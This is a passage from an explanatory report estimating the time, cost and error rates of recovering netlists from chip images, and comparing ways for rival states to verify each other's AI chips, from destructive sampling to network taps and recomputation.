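Both LOCA and RTLREX start from a netlist with no errors, in which the function of every gate is known. Images of a chip rarely provide that. Suppose the recognition software misreads one wire in the counter and connects both inputs of the AND gate g18 to n4. The simple electrical checks would miss this error, but the recovered circuit would count 0, 1, 6, 7 and repeat. LOCA could still write code that matches the faulty netlist and prove the two equivalent, because the proof doesn't check either against the chip.

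At SAMSEM's best error rate, a netlist with 5,000 wires would contain about 31 errors. An error in a counter would make the code that describes it longer, since "count + 1" would no longer be accurate. The extra code could be useful, because if 31 bits of a 32-bit counter follow a pattern and one doesn't, the odd one is probably a recognition error or a deliberate change, and the analyst can check the image. To find out how well this works, researchers would have to test their programs on netlists with realistic errors, as Karadağ and colleagues suggest.

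Unknown gate functions cause a different problem. To imitate camouflaged cells, Efe and colleagues gave each type of gate in a 43-gate design a false label, for example calling every AND gate an OR gate. They then counted the possible ways to assign real functions to the labels. Even when they used knowledge of how the defender had prepared the netlist, 379 assignments remained after filtering by simulation. The team ran LOCA on the correct assignment and eight of the others. The correct one gave the shortest code, but the difference was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. LOCA can prove that its code is equivalent to the netlist under any assignment it is given, so the proof doesn't help identify the correct one.

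A laboratory with good images can usually work out what most cells do from their transistors. But even a few uncertain cells leave many possible netlists. If ten cells could each be either an inverter or a buffer, there are 1,024 possibilities.

The test designs are also tiny compared with a modern processor, which can have billions of transistors. A chip of 100 million gates, a size that some chips had already passed in 2009, is about 20,000 times as large as the largest design that the final version of LOCA recovered, about 4,800 times as large as the 80386 subset, and about 1,100 times as large as the largest RTLREX netlist. Even the two ordinary small processors in Rao and Sisco's tests have about 91,000 and 111,000 gates.

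LOCA's first stage should scale fairly well, since agents can rewrite thousands of cones at once and each proof covers only one cone. The two final proofs cover the whole design and are harder to scale. They took at most 251 seconds together on the designs tested, but Efe and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs limit how large a design can be. LOCA also assumes a circuit with a single clock and known reset values, while large chips commonly have many clocks.

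An analyst could use a program like DANA to help divide a large netlist into blocks, and then recover each block separately. Chips repeat many of their blocks, so the analyst might need to interpret each kind only once and check that the copies match. Combining these programs is still difficult, because Karadağ and colleagues found that the programs often use incompatible formats or need cleaner input than the previous program produces. They also found that nobody has automated the whole process, and that experts still do the last step, understanding the recovered algorithm, by hand.

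## Time and cost for a modern AI chip

The US government has been trying to speed up chip inspection since 2007. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that no existing test could detect a sabotaged chip, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*. The defence research agency DARPA then started a programme called TRUST. The defence contractor Raytheon received contracts worth about $33 million to develop inspection methods, and the University of Southern California received a $13 million contract to supply test chips.

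DARPA's *TRUST* describes three one-year phases. In each successive phase, contractors had to examine more transistors in less time, catch more of the changes and raise fewer false alarms. Any change to a chip counted, whether or not it was malicious.

IRIS followed in 2010 and was more ambitious. It is unrelated to Huang's infrared method of the same name. According to DARPA's summary, the aim was to work out what a chip does without destroying it, given only limited specifications. DARPA also wanted to predict how long chips would last by testing a few samples. The University of Southern California again supplied test chips, under awards listed by Defense Industry Daily at $6.6 million and $8.4 million. A Phase III grant, recorded in Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III*, ran until May 2018.

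IRIS produced a microscope that scans a chip with a narrow infrared laser beam. DARPA (2014) announced that the research institute SRI International had delivered it to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, to examine suspect chips, including some that police had confiscated. Infrared light cannot separate the finest wires on a modern chip, so this microscope could not produce a complete netlist from images alone, although the announcement mentions probing circuits at "nanometer levels". The intelligence agency IARPA supported destructive methods through RAVEN, the project behind much of the work on 10-nanometre chips described earlier.

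DARPA's public descriptions of TRUST and IRIS don't include the speeds it required, so the time needed for a current AI chip has to be estimated from published scan rates.

### How much there is to photograph

The most advanced printing machines in wide use can print chips of up to about 800 square millimetres, and Nvidia and Google design chips that large, Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported in September 2026. The next generation of machines prints finer features but can currently print only smaller chips. ASML, which makes them, plans to remove that restriction by using larger masks. Future AI chips will therefore probably be as large as today's, with more detail in each square millimetre.

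Nvidia's Rubin processor contains two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, each as large as a lithography machine can print. Nvidia says the two dies have 336 billion transistors in total. The package also holds memory chips in stacks of 12. The estimates below cover one 800-square-millimetre die and exclude the memory.

*ISSCC*, an article about chips presented at an engineering conference, reports that IBM's Telum II processor has 18 layers of metal and 165 billion vias on 600 square millimetres. Suppose the AI die also has 18 metal layers, with 17 layers of vias between them and three layers at the bottom, as on the chip that Patel and colleagues took apart. The laboratory then has to photograph 38 layers with a total area of 30,400 square millimetres, about half a sheet of A4 paper. Baker and colleagues quote a figure from ASML of up to 100 layers for modern chips. With 100 layers, the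 area to photograph would be more than twice as large.

The pixels have to be very small to resolve the wires. In N3E, a recent process from the chipmaker TSMC, the closest wires repeat every 23 nanometres, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead*. If the wires and gaps are equally wide, each is 11.5 nanometres across, or just over two 5-nanometre pixels. With 10-nanometre pixels, each would be barely more than one pixel wide, so many pixels would contain part of a wire and part of a gap. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer of the AI die has 32 trillion pixels.

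The upper layers have wider wires, so they need less detailed images. If 20-nanometre pixels were enough for half of the layers, the total number of pixels would fall by 47%. The estimates below do not include this saving.

### Estimates for electron microscopes

In the four-chip study, Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of a 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to photograph one layer of the AI die and 130 years to photograph all 38. At their rates for the other chips, one layer would take between 1.1 and 4.6 years. They used an ordinary microscope for a small academic experiment, so these figures are a poor guide to what a well-funded laboratory could do.

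Neuroscience offers a better comparison. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) describes a project in which researchers cut a cubic millimetre of human brain into slices 33 nanometres thick and imaged them with a 61-beam electron microscope, using 4-nanometre pixels. The slices had a total area of about 30,300 square millimetres, almost exactly the same as the 38 layers of the AI die. The imaging took 326 days.

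Newer microscopes have more beams. Zeiss sells one with 91 and says it photographs a square millimetre in less than two minutes with 4-nanometre pixels. The table compares these rates with those of a single beam that spends 1.5 microseconds on each pixel and of the 331-beam microscope described earlier. The rate for the 331-beam microscope includes one second per picture for moving and focusing.

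| Microscope and source of the rate | Pixel size | One layer | 38 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beam, Puschner and colleagues at 28 nanometres | Not stated | 3.4 years | 130 years |
| One beam, scanning time only | 5 nm | 1.5 years | 58 years |
| 61 beams, brain project in Collins and colleagues | 4 nm | 9 days | 11 months |
| 91 beams, advertised by Zeiss | 4 nm | 27 hours | 6 weeks |
| 331 beams, demonstration on a graphics processor | 5 nm | 9 hours | 2 weeks |

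The last two rows are optimistic because they assume the microscope runs without a break and every picture is good. Zeiss also shows a picture of a polished chip that the 91-beam microscope took in 1.5 seconds, covering a hexagon 132 micrometres across. The AI die would need about 71,000 such pictures per layer. With one second between pictures, a layer would take 49 hours and the whole die 11 weeks.

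Halving the pixel width again, to 2.5 nanometres, would quadruple the scanning time. Using ten microscopes would cut the time to a tenth, but only if the laboratory has enough copies of the chip. With one copy, the laboratory has to photograph and remove each layer before it can photograph the next. Baker and colleagues propose stripping each copy to a different layer, which would take 38 copies. They also expect a laboratory to need several samples of each layer to remove noise, which would multiply the number of chips.

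Removing the layers also takes time. At the rate Patel and colleagues achieved with a narrow ion beam, a single milling step across 800 square millimetres would take about four to five months, so a laboratory would need a broad ion beam or another method that treats the whole die at once. If it could remove and check one layer a day, preparation would add 38 days, nearly as long as scanning with 91 beams.

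### Estimates for X-rays

X-ray imaging avoids delayering but is far slower. At the rate of the 2019 close-up at the Swiss Light Source, imaging the AI die would take about 3,800 years. If the upgraded synchrotron delivers 40 times as many usable X-rays and the whole gain goes into speed, the time would fall to about 96 years.

But the close-up had a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, too coarse for wires 11.5 nanometres wide. By the fourth-power rule, a resolution of 10 nanometres takes about 13 times the exposure, so even the upgraded source would need around 1,200 years. The 10,000-fold increase in X-rays that Levi and Aeppli hope for would cut the time to about five years.

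The newest published rate comes from the NIST instrument that works without a synchrotron. Fonseca and colleagues used it to scan 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours. At that rate, scanning the whole AI die would take 7,600 years if its wiring is 10 micrometres deep, and the images would be too coarse to show the fine wires.

The fast method at the Diamond synchrotron takes less time, up to three hours for a cube 20 micrometres wide. But the laboratory would have to cut the die into two million such cubes, and scanning them all would take up to 700 years. For now, electron microscopes are the only realistic way to get a complete netlist of a large chip.

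### How much time faster analysis would save

AI has mostly sped up the work after imaging. In the four-chip study, imaging took about 146 hours in total and analysis about 14, so instant analysis would have reduced the combined time by only about 9%. The percentage would be smaller if the total included sample preparation.

With a faster microscope and a harder task, analysing the images can take longer than capturing them. Puschner and colleagues only had to check one layer of cells, but recovering a netlist requires tracing every wire. SAMSEM would take about 50 days per trillion pixels to do this on one H100 processor. At 4 nanometres per pixel, a layer of the AI die has 50 trillion pixels, so it would take 2,500 days. The 91-beam microscope could photograph the layer in 27 hours, so a laboratory would need more than 2,000 H100s to analyse the images as fast as the microscope takes them.

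In brain mapping, Collins and colleagues already consider image processing a larger bottleneck than imaging, mainly because software still can't trace brain cells accurately enough without human help. Better software might therefore help a laboratory with several fast microscopes a lot, but it would do little for one with a single slow microscope.

### Ways AI could shorten the imaging

AI can also reduce the number of electrons a microscope needs to collect. *Review of Deep Learning Applications to Structural Proteomics* (2025) describes Topaz-Denoise, a program that removes noise from electron-microscope images of frozen proteins. Its developers trained it on pairs of noisy pictures of the same object. Only the noise differs within each pair, so the network learns to keep what the pictures share, and training requires no clean pictures. A chip laboratory could make such pairs by scanning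 some tiles twice.

Topaz-Denoise allows exposures to be 75 to 90% shorter, but the microscope takes only 15 to 65% more pictures in the same time. These figures imply that exposure had taken up at most about half of the microscope's time. The rest was spent on tasks such as moving and focusing, which noise removal does not speed up.

On the AI die, the time saved by cutting exposure by 90% would depend on the microscope. With one beam and 5-nanometre pixels, scanning a layer takes 556 days, and the one second spent moving and focusing for each of the 1.9 million pictures adds 22 days. The cut would make this work about seven times faster. With the 91-beam microscope, each scan would shrink from 1.5 seconds to 0.15, but the one-second pause after it would remain, so the work would be only 2.2 times faster.

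Noise removal can also invent or erase details. The Topaz-Denoise paper recommends using the cleaned pictures only for viewing and finding proteins, and reconstructing a protein's structure from the original data. Similarly, a chip inspector could use cleaned pictures to find suspicious places, then photograph them again with a longer exposure.

Selective scanning builds this second look into the process. The microscope scans a tile quickly, a neural network picks out the parts that need more detail, and the microscope scans only those parts again slowly. Athey, Sawmya and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of smart imaging runtime*, worked out when this saves time. In its simplest form, their model for one tile is:

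    time = move + quick scan + computing + share rescanned × slow scan

The assumed times for a tile of 12,000 by 12,000 pixels are 4 seconds for moving, 14.4 for the quick scan, 28.8 for computing and 144 for a full slow scan. If a tenth of the tile is rescanned slowly, the total is about 62 seconds, compared with 148 for an ordinary slow scan with one move. That is 2.4 times faster, although the microscope scans 90% of the tile at ten times the usual speed. If the network selects more than about 70% of the tile for rescanning, the method is slower than an ordinary scan.

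Part of the computing can run while the microscope photographs the next tile. When Athey and colleagues tried this on mouse brain, about three quarters of the computing time overlapped with imaging in one test. But the rescans took longer than expected from the number of pixels, partly because the beam had to jump between separate areas. With smaller tiles, moving the sample took so much of the time that running the computing in parallel no longer gave an advantage.

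Selective scanning works best when the important details are rare. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* notes that the connections between cells fill only about 0.009% of a mouse brain, and similarly considers whether the rest could receive a lower X-ray dose. Chips are much more crowded, and the Telum II averages about 16 vias per square micrometre in each via layer. Rescanning a 50-nanometre square around each via would still cover only about 4% of the area, so the saving could be large if the quick scan found them all. If the quick scan missed a via, or a wire added in an area that should be empty, the slow scan would not cover it.

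A bigger obstacle is that the fastest microscopes may be unable to scan selectively. In Zeiss's design, all the beams scan in step, so the microscope can presumably skip only whole fields of view. In a typical via layer, a field of about 11,000 square micrometres would contain about 180,000 vias, so hardly any fields would be empty. Selective scanning therefore suits single-beam microscopes, but even with a fivefold saving, one of these would still need more than a decade to scan the AI die.

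Photographing only part of the chip saves much more time. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as a security module that checks the chip's software. If the module covers one square millimetre, a microscope working at the 28-nanometre rate of Puschner and colleagues could photograph all 38 layers in about two months, and the 91-beam microscope could do it in little more than an hour of imaging. The inspector would also have to trace the module's connections to the rest of the chip because, as Baker and colleagues warn, the module could be a decoy.

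Repetition helps in a similar way. Rubin has 224 copies of its main computing block, so someone who only wants to understand the design could photograph one copy in full detail. Photographing one copy isn't enough to rule out a hardware Trojan, since an attacker could change just one of the others.

AI might save the most time by keeping the microscope busy. At its top speed, the 61-beam microscope in the brain project could have scanned all the slices in 18 days, but the work took 326. Some of the difference probably came from slower scanning to get better pictures, and some from handling and focusing on thousands of separate slices. A chip layer should need less handling, and an AI system that detected a blurred picture immediately and refocused could reduce the lost time further. The trial at Argonne, in which an AI agent chose where to point an X-ray beam, suggests this kind of control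 is possible.

The same approach could improve preparation. Instruments already detect which material an ion beam is removing, and software could use that information to adjust the beam across the die.

### Skilled labour

These estimates cover only machine time. People also have to prepare the chips, adjust the software and correct its output, and on a large die the corrections could take longer than everything else.

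One of Rubin's two dies should have about 168 billion transistors. If each gate uses four, as a NAND gate does, and drives one wire, the die has 42 billion wires. The real number is probably lower, because much of a processor is memory, which has a more regular structure. At SAMSEM's best rate of 0.62 errors per 100 wires, the netlist would contain 260 million errors. Checking each for one minute would take a person about 2,400 years of full-time work, even with a layout file that shows where the errors are.

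Vias would add comparatively little work. At the Telum II's via density, the AI die would have 220 billion vias. If the software read 99.9999% of them correctly, it would make 220,000 errors, which would take one person about two years to correct.

No laboratory could employ enough people to correct 260 million errors, so a complete netlist of a chip this size requires much more accurate software, automatic correction, or both. Brain mapping gives some reason for optimism. Collins and colleagues describe RoboEM, a program that corrects mistakes in automatically traced brain cells. Its developers estimated that it costs 400 times less than paying people for work of the same accuracy. A program that did as well on chips would reduce the cost of the corrections to that of about six person-years of work. But RoboEM still makes about as many mistakes as people do, and it has not had to deal with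 deliberate attempts to hide the structure it is tracing.

This is a stronger argument for AI than the 9% of machine time in the four-chip study. Faster software would barely have helped Puschner and colleagues, who had to review only 554 flagged changes and false alarms across four small chips. For a large AI chip, recovering the netlist could be impossible without automatic correction.

### What it would cost

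The 61-beam microscope in the brain project cost about $4 million, according to Collins and colleagues. If it lasts ten years, 326 days of use would account for about $360,000 of that price, not counting staff, maintenance and sample preparation. A government could buy 25 such microscopes for $100 million. At the brain project's pace, they could photograph one AI die in about 13 days if enough copies of the chip were ready.

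Some brain laboratories use cheaper instruments. One group bought and modified six second-hand transmission electron microscopes for a total of $1.5 million, then photographed a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six months. These microscopes send electrons through slices tens of nanometres thick. A chip layer normally sits on silicon far too thick for that, so a laboratory would first have to find a way to cut the chip into such slices.

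Storing the images is cheap. At one byte per pixel, the 38 layers take up 1.9 million gigabytes, which would cost about $21,000 at the 2023 disk price that Collins and colleagues give.

Computing could cost more than the microscope. Running SAMSEM on every layer at 4 nanometres per pixel would take about 2.3 million H100 hours, or $4.6 million per die at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Using fewer points per patch would cut that cost by more than half, and faster processors would also reduce it.

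## Inspecting the chips of a rival party

Most of the inspectors described so far distrust one party, usually the factory. Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which two rival states agree on rules for AI and each wants evidence that the other is keeping them. The rules might require a new model to pass certain safety tests before wide release, for example. The state under inspection may have designed, manufactured and installed the AI chips in its own data centres. Its government may also have told all the companies involved to help it cheat.

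The chips matter because they could supply the evidence inspectors need. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved low-level software, could make the chip sign a record of every job it runs. Inspectors could check these records without seeing the data. But a chip with a hardware Trojan could leave a job out or sign a false record. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current AI chips are probably too weak for this purpose even without sabotage. A manufacturer usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips it has already sold, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 processors would cost $120 billion.

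### Matching a chip to its code

An inspector who trusts nobody on the other side has to establish that the chip matches its layout file, that the layout file matches the RTL, and that the RTL is harmless. The four-chip experiment described earlier tested whether chips matched their layout files, at least for the cells. Hardware design attestation, the open problem mentioned at the start, would show that the layout matches the RTL. Baker and colleagues found that it had received little or no research by early 2025. Companies normally don't need it because they trust their own designers to do this check.

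One approach is to extract a netlist from the scanned layout and prove that it behaves like the code. In the earlier example, the code sets q to "not (a and b)", but the layout might contain an AND gate followed by an inverter instead of a NAND gate. The circuits look different but do the same thing, so the inspector needs a proof of equivalence. This is easier than LOCA's task because the code already exists. But a netlist leaves out analog effects. Baker and colleagues add that the inspector must therefore also check the layout for analog additions, such as a trigger that slowly collects charge.

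The inspector could instead run the design software on the code and see whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues warn that these programs may give a different result each time, and that running them on a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The software may also be compromised. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) uses an open-source design flow to show how an attack on the design tools, or on software they depend on, can affect the design. If the rival's designers and the inspector ran the same compromised tool, their layouts could match and contain the same Trojan.

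Even if everything matches, someone must still check the code for backdoors. Baker and colleagues suggest formal proofs for small, critical parts, and think AI tools may help find weaknesses. The laboratory may also have to read the chip's first-stage firmware from the images, because malicious firmware could give a false report about itself. A scan could also expose false specifications, such as a chip that is faster than its owner declared, which would let the owner run extra work without reporting it.

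### How many chips to destroy

Baker and colleagues propose delayering a random sample of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise suggests that inspectors review the design and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match it. The number of chips they need to check depends on how many the rival has altered.

If a fraction f of the chips is altered, a randomly chosen chip is genuine with probability 1 − f. The probability that n chosen chips are all genuine is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times, so:

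    chance of catching at least one = 1 - (1 - f)^n

| Share of chips altered | Samples for a 95% chance of catching one | Chance with only 29 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 29 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% |

The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. Inspectors can learn as much from about 300 samples when there are a million chips as when there are 50,000.

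Inspectors may need to sample more chips over time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) makes this point about a related scheme, in which inspectors check sampled chips for traces of a forbidden training run. As chips and algorithms improve, the same run needs fewer chips. If the run's share of a state's chips falls from 10% to 1%, inspectors need about 300 samples instead of 29.

The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, this has the same effect as halving f, and catching an alteration present in 1% of chips takes 598 samples. More samples don't help if the laboratory can't see the alteration. For example, the via comparison would miss a swap of two cells with identical via patterns on every copy.

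The number of false alarms also grows with the number of chips inspected. The original software in the four-chip experiment raised 360 false alarms on a 28-nanometre chip of about one square millimetre. At that rate, inspecting 300 such chips would produce 108,000. One person spending a minute on each would need about a year of full-time work to check them.

To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest working in parallel across layers, copies and beams, and perhaps cutting each chip into vertical slices. Some of these shortcuts weaken the sampling. If the laboratory strips 38 copies of the AI die from the previous section, each to a different layer, it sees only one layer of each copy. It will then find a Trojan that changes a single via layer only if the altered chip is the copy stripped to that layer. The 38 copies therefore count as roughly one sample, and 299 samples would take about 11,400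 chips. At Baker and colleagues' figure of $30,000 per H100, those chips would cost about $340 million, compared with $9 million for 299 chips.

Scanning several copies of the same layer helps remove noise, but averaging ten copies would also reduce the contrast of a change in just one of them to a tenth, so the software would have to compare the copies before averaging them. Extra beams avoid both problems because the laboratory can still photograph every layer of every chip it samples.

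At its advertised speed, one 91-beam microscope would take about 35 years to image 299 complete AI dies. If the inspectors scanned only a one-square-millimetre security module on each die, the imaging would take about 16 days.

### When one altered chip is enough

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) explains that the value of sampling depends on how the rival might cheat. If the rival has to alter a large share of its hardware, random inspection is a serious obstacle. But one altered device inside a group of AI chips that share unencrypted data might give an outsider access to all of that data.

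If one chip in a batch of 100,000 is altered, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 chips.

Sampling can limit how many chips are likely to be altered, but it can't show that a particular chip is unaltered. For that, an inspector has to examine the chip and leave it working. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that no known non-destructive technique can image the tens of billions of transistors on a leading chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one doesn't show that another is unaltered. X-ray ptychography is still far too slow for such inspections.

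*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic about small security chips made under supervision. It proposes randomly assigning the chips from each production line to different testing facilities and fully imaging a random subset. An attacker would have to sabotage factory equipment without the overseers noticing, rig the random assignment so that the altered chips all went to a facility the attacker controlled, and avoid detection in the final imaging. The paper considers this extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips. Most of the protection comes from the overseers and the random assignment, since imaging a small subset would almost certainly miss a single altered chip.

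### Between the check and the use

Huang points out that a chip can change between the time of the check and the time of use. What Huang calls an "evil courier" could swap a chip on its way back from a synchrotron, and the label would not reveal the swap. Huang once dissolved the packaging of memory cards that were all labeled as the same Kingston product and found a wide variety of chips inside.

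In a rival's data centre, this gap could last for years. The rival runs the building and could replace a circuit board overnight. Infrared inspection works on a chip in place, but the inspector would still have to repeat it after every opportunity for a swap.

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes an electronic safeguard called a liveness ping. The inspector sends each device a coded challenge every few seconds, and the device answers using a secret key stored in its hardware. If someone removes the device to alter it, the answers stop. But a rival who copied the key, perhaps while making the chip, could answer from a substitute. The paper therefore suggests that both sides monitor the supply chain and that inspectors watch the installation.

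### What the inspected party gives away

To check a chip against its design, the inspector needs the layout file and the code, which are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts strong resistance from companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, and from governments that would see disclosure as an economic or even military risk.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss may be smaller than it first appears, because much of the design information for leading AI chips has reportedly been stolen already and outside scrutiny could increase customers' confidence in the product. The reported theft is a weak argument, though, because a company that has lost its old designs still wants to protect its next one.

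Anonymous cell outlines are enough for an inspector to look for cells changed at the factory. But an inspector who also distrusts the designer has to understand the circuit to judge whether it is harmless.

A computer could compare the images with the secret design and report only whether they match. But as Baker and colleagues note, both sides would first need a computer they trust, which brings back the original problem. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral verification bodies and ways to share data without revealing secrets. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage.

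### Checking the inspector

The inspected state also has reason to worry about false accusations. By the time an inspector claims to have found a Trojan, delayering has destroyed much of the evidence. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from an academic workshop, considers stopping the delayering halfway and keeping the rest of the chip as proof. But a half-destroyed chip may no longer be able to identify itself with its secret key.

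The notes also suggest secretly adding deliberately altered chips to the batch and revealing which ones after the results are in. This would expose a laboratory that did no real work, but it would not settle what to do if the laboratory flagged a chip that was supposed to be genuine. The participants therefore suggest doing the analysis in public, like some vote recounts. Rival states could also choose chips by a random process that neither controls, and each could then analyse its own sample.

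The microscope needs checking too, because it relies on chips and software that somebody else made, and a compromised program could erase an extra via from every image. To reduce this risk, the laboratories could use microscopes and software from different suppliers and keep the raw measurements.

### Verification without inspecting the silicon

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that avoids deep inspection of silicon. Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to building processors that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya cites Trojans that change only the doping, and nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

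Cankaya's system monitors the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. Network taps on the cables between the group and the outside world copy the traffic and calculate hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if the data change. The taps send only the hashes to the inspecting state. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the data centre's owner the same signal, so the owner can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

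The owner stores the original data. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre. The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. They rerun the recorded work and release a result only if they agree. The heavy calculations can run on an AI chip that nobody trusts, because the controlling computer doesn't send it the answer the owner claimed, so a compromised chip could match a false claim only by chance.

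The parts that both sides must inspect contain no logic circuits. The simplest splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that rewrites the parts of network messages where a chip could hide information and evens out the messages' timing. An altered AI chip could still do secret work behind this gateway, but it would have trouble getting the results out.

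Sampling is much cheaper here because the inspecting state samples records instead of destroying chips. By the same formula, checking 3,000 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false report if false reports make up 0.1% of the total. A lower chance may still deter a state that wants to cheat in secret. Cankaya argues that cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

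The system needs guards, cameras and sensors to stop data from bypassing the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much easier to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. The taps also can't find a secret data centre. The working paper is an early draft, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet built a high-speed gateway of this kind entirely in hardware.

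Even with this system, each side must still trust the chips in its own computers. Cankaya admits that securing even those computers against sabotage can take years. A state that buys all its chips from rivals would have no trusted chips to start with.

Cankaya's backup plan is zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data, so the inspecting state would not need its own computers in the sealed room. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs can cover the training of the most advanced models. The proofs still take a lot of computation. One system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

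### What each approach has to trust

| Approach | What the inspector has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delayering a random sample | The random selection, the microscope, the recognition software, and the other chips' similarity to the sample | Rare alterations and changes that look like the original |
| X-ray ptychography | The instrument, the reconstruction software, and everyone who handles the chip afterwards | Changes outside the scanned area or too small to resolve |
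| Infrared imaging with an electrical test | The camera, the reference design, and the estimate of how much circuitry a fake test result needs | Changes to the upper wiring that the test doesn't exercise |
| Network taps and recomputation | The guards and sensors, the inspector's own computers, and the optical parts | Small leaks past the taps and secret data centres |

For the AI chips that rivals already run, Cankaya's approach looks more practical. It doesn't require a complete image of a huge chip, and it still works if the chip has a Trojan that no microscope can see. Its weaknesses are mostly in buildings, cables and guards, which inspectors can check again.

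Silicon inspection could still help secure the much smaller chips that monitor AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate processor of this kind, which would also enforce agreed rules. The processor's makers could publish its design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. The paper also suggests using FPGAs, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. Their uniform structure might make irregularities easier to spot. The user can also choose among several configurations that do the same job, so a factory would struggle to predict which part to sabotage.

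Sampling is also more manageable at this size. If the monitoring chip were about 16 square millimetres, the size of the Baochip-1x, the 91-beam microscope could photograph one layer of 299 copies in about a week, compared with almost a year for the same layer of 299 AI dies.
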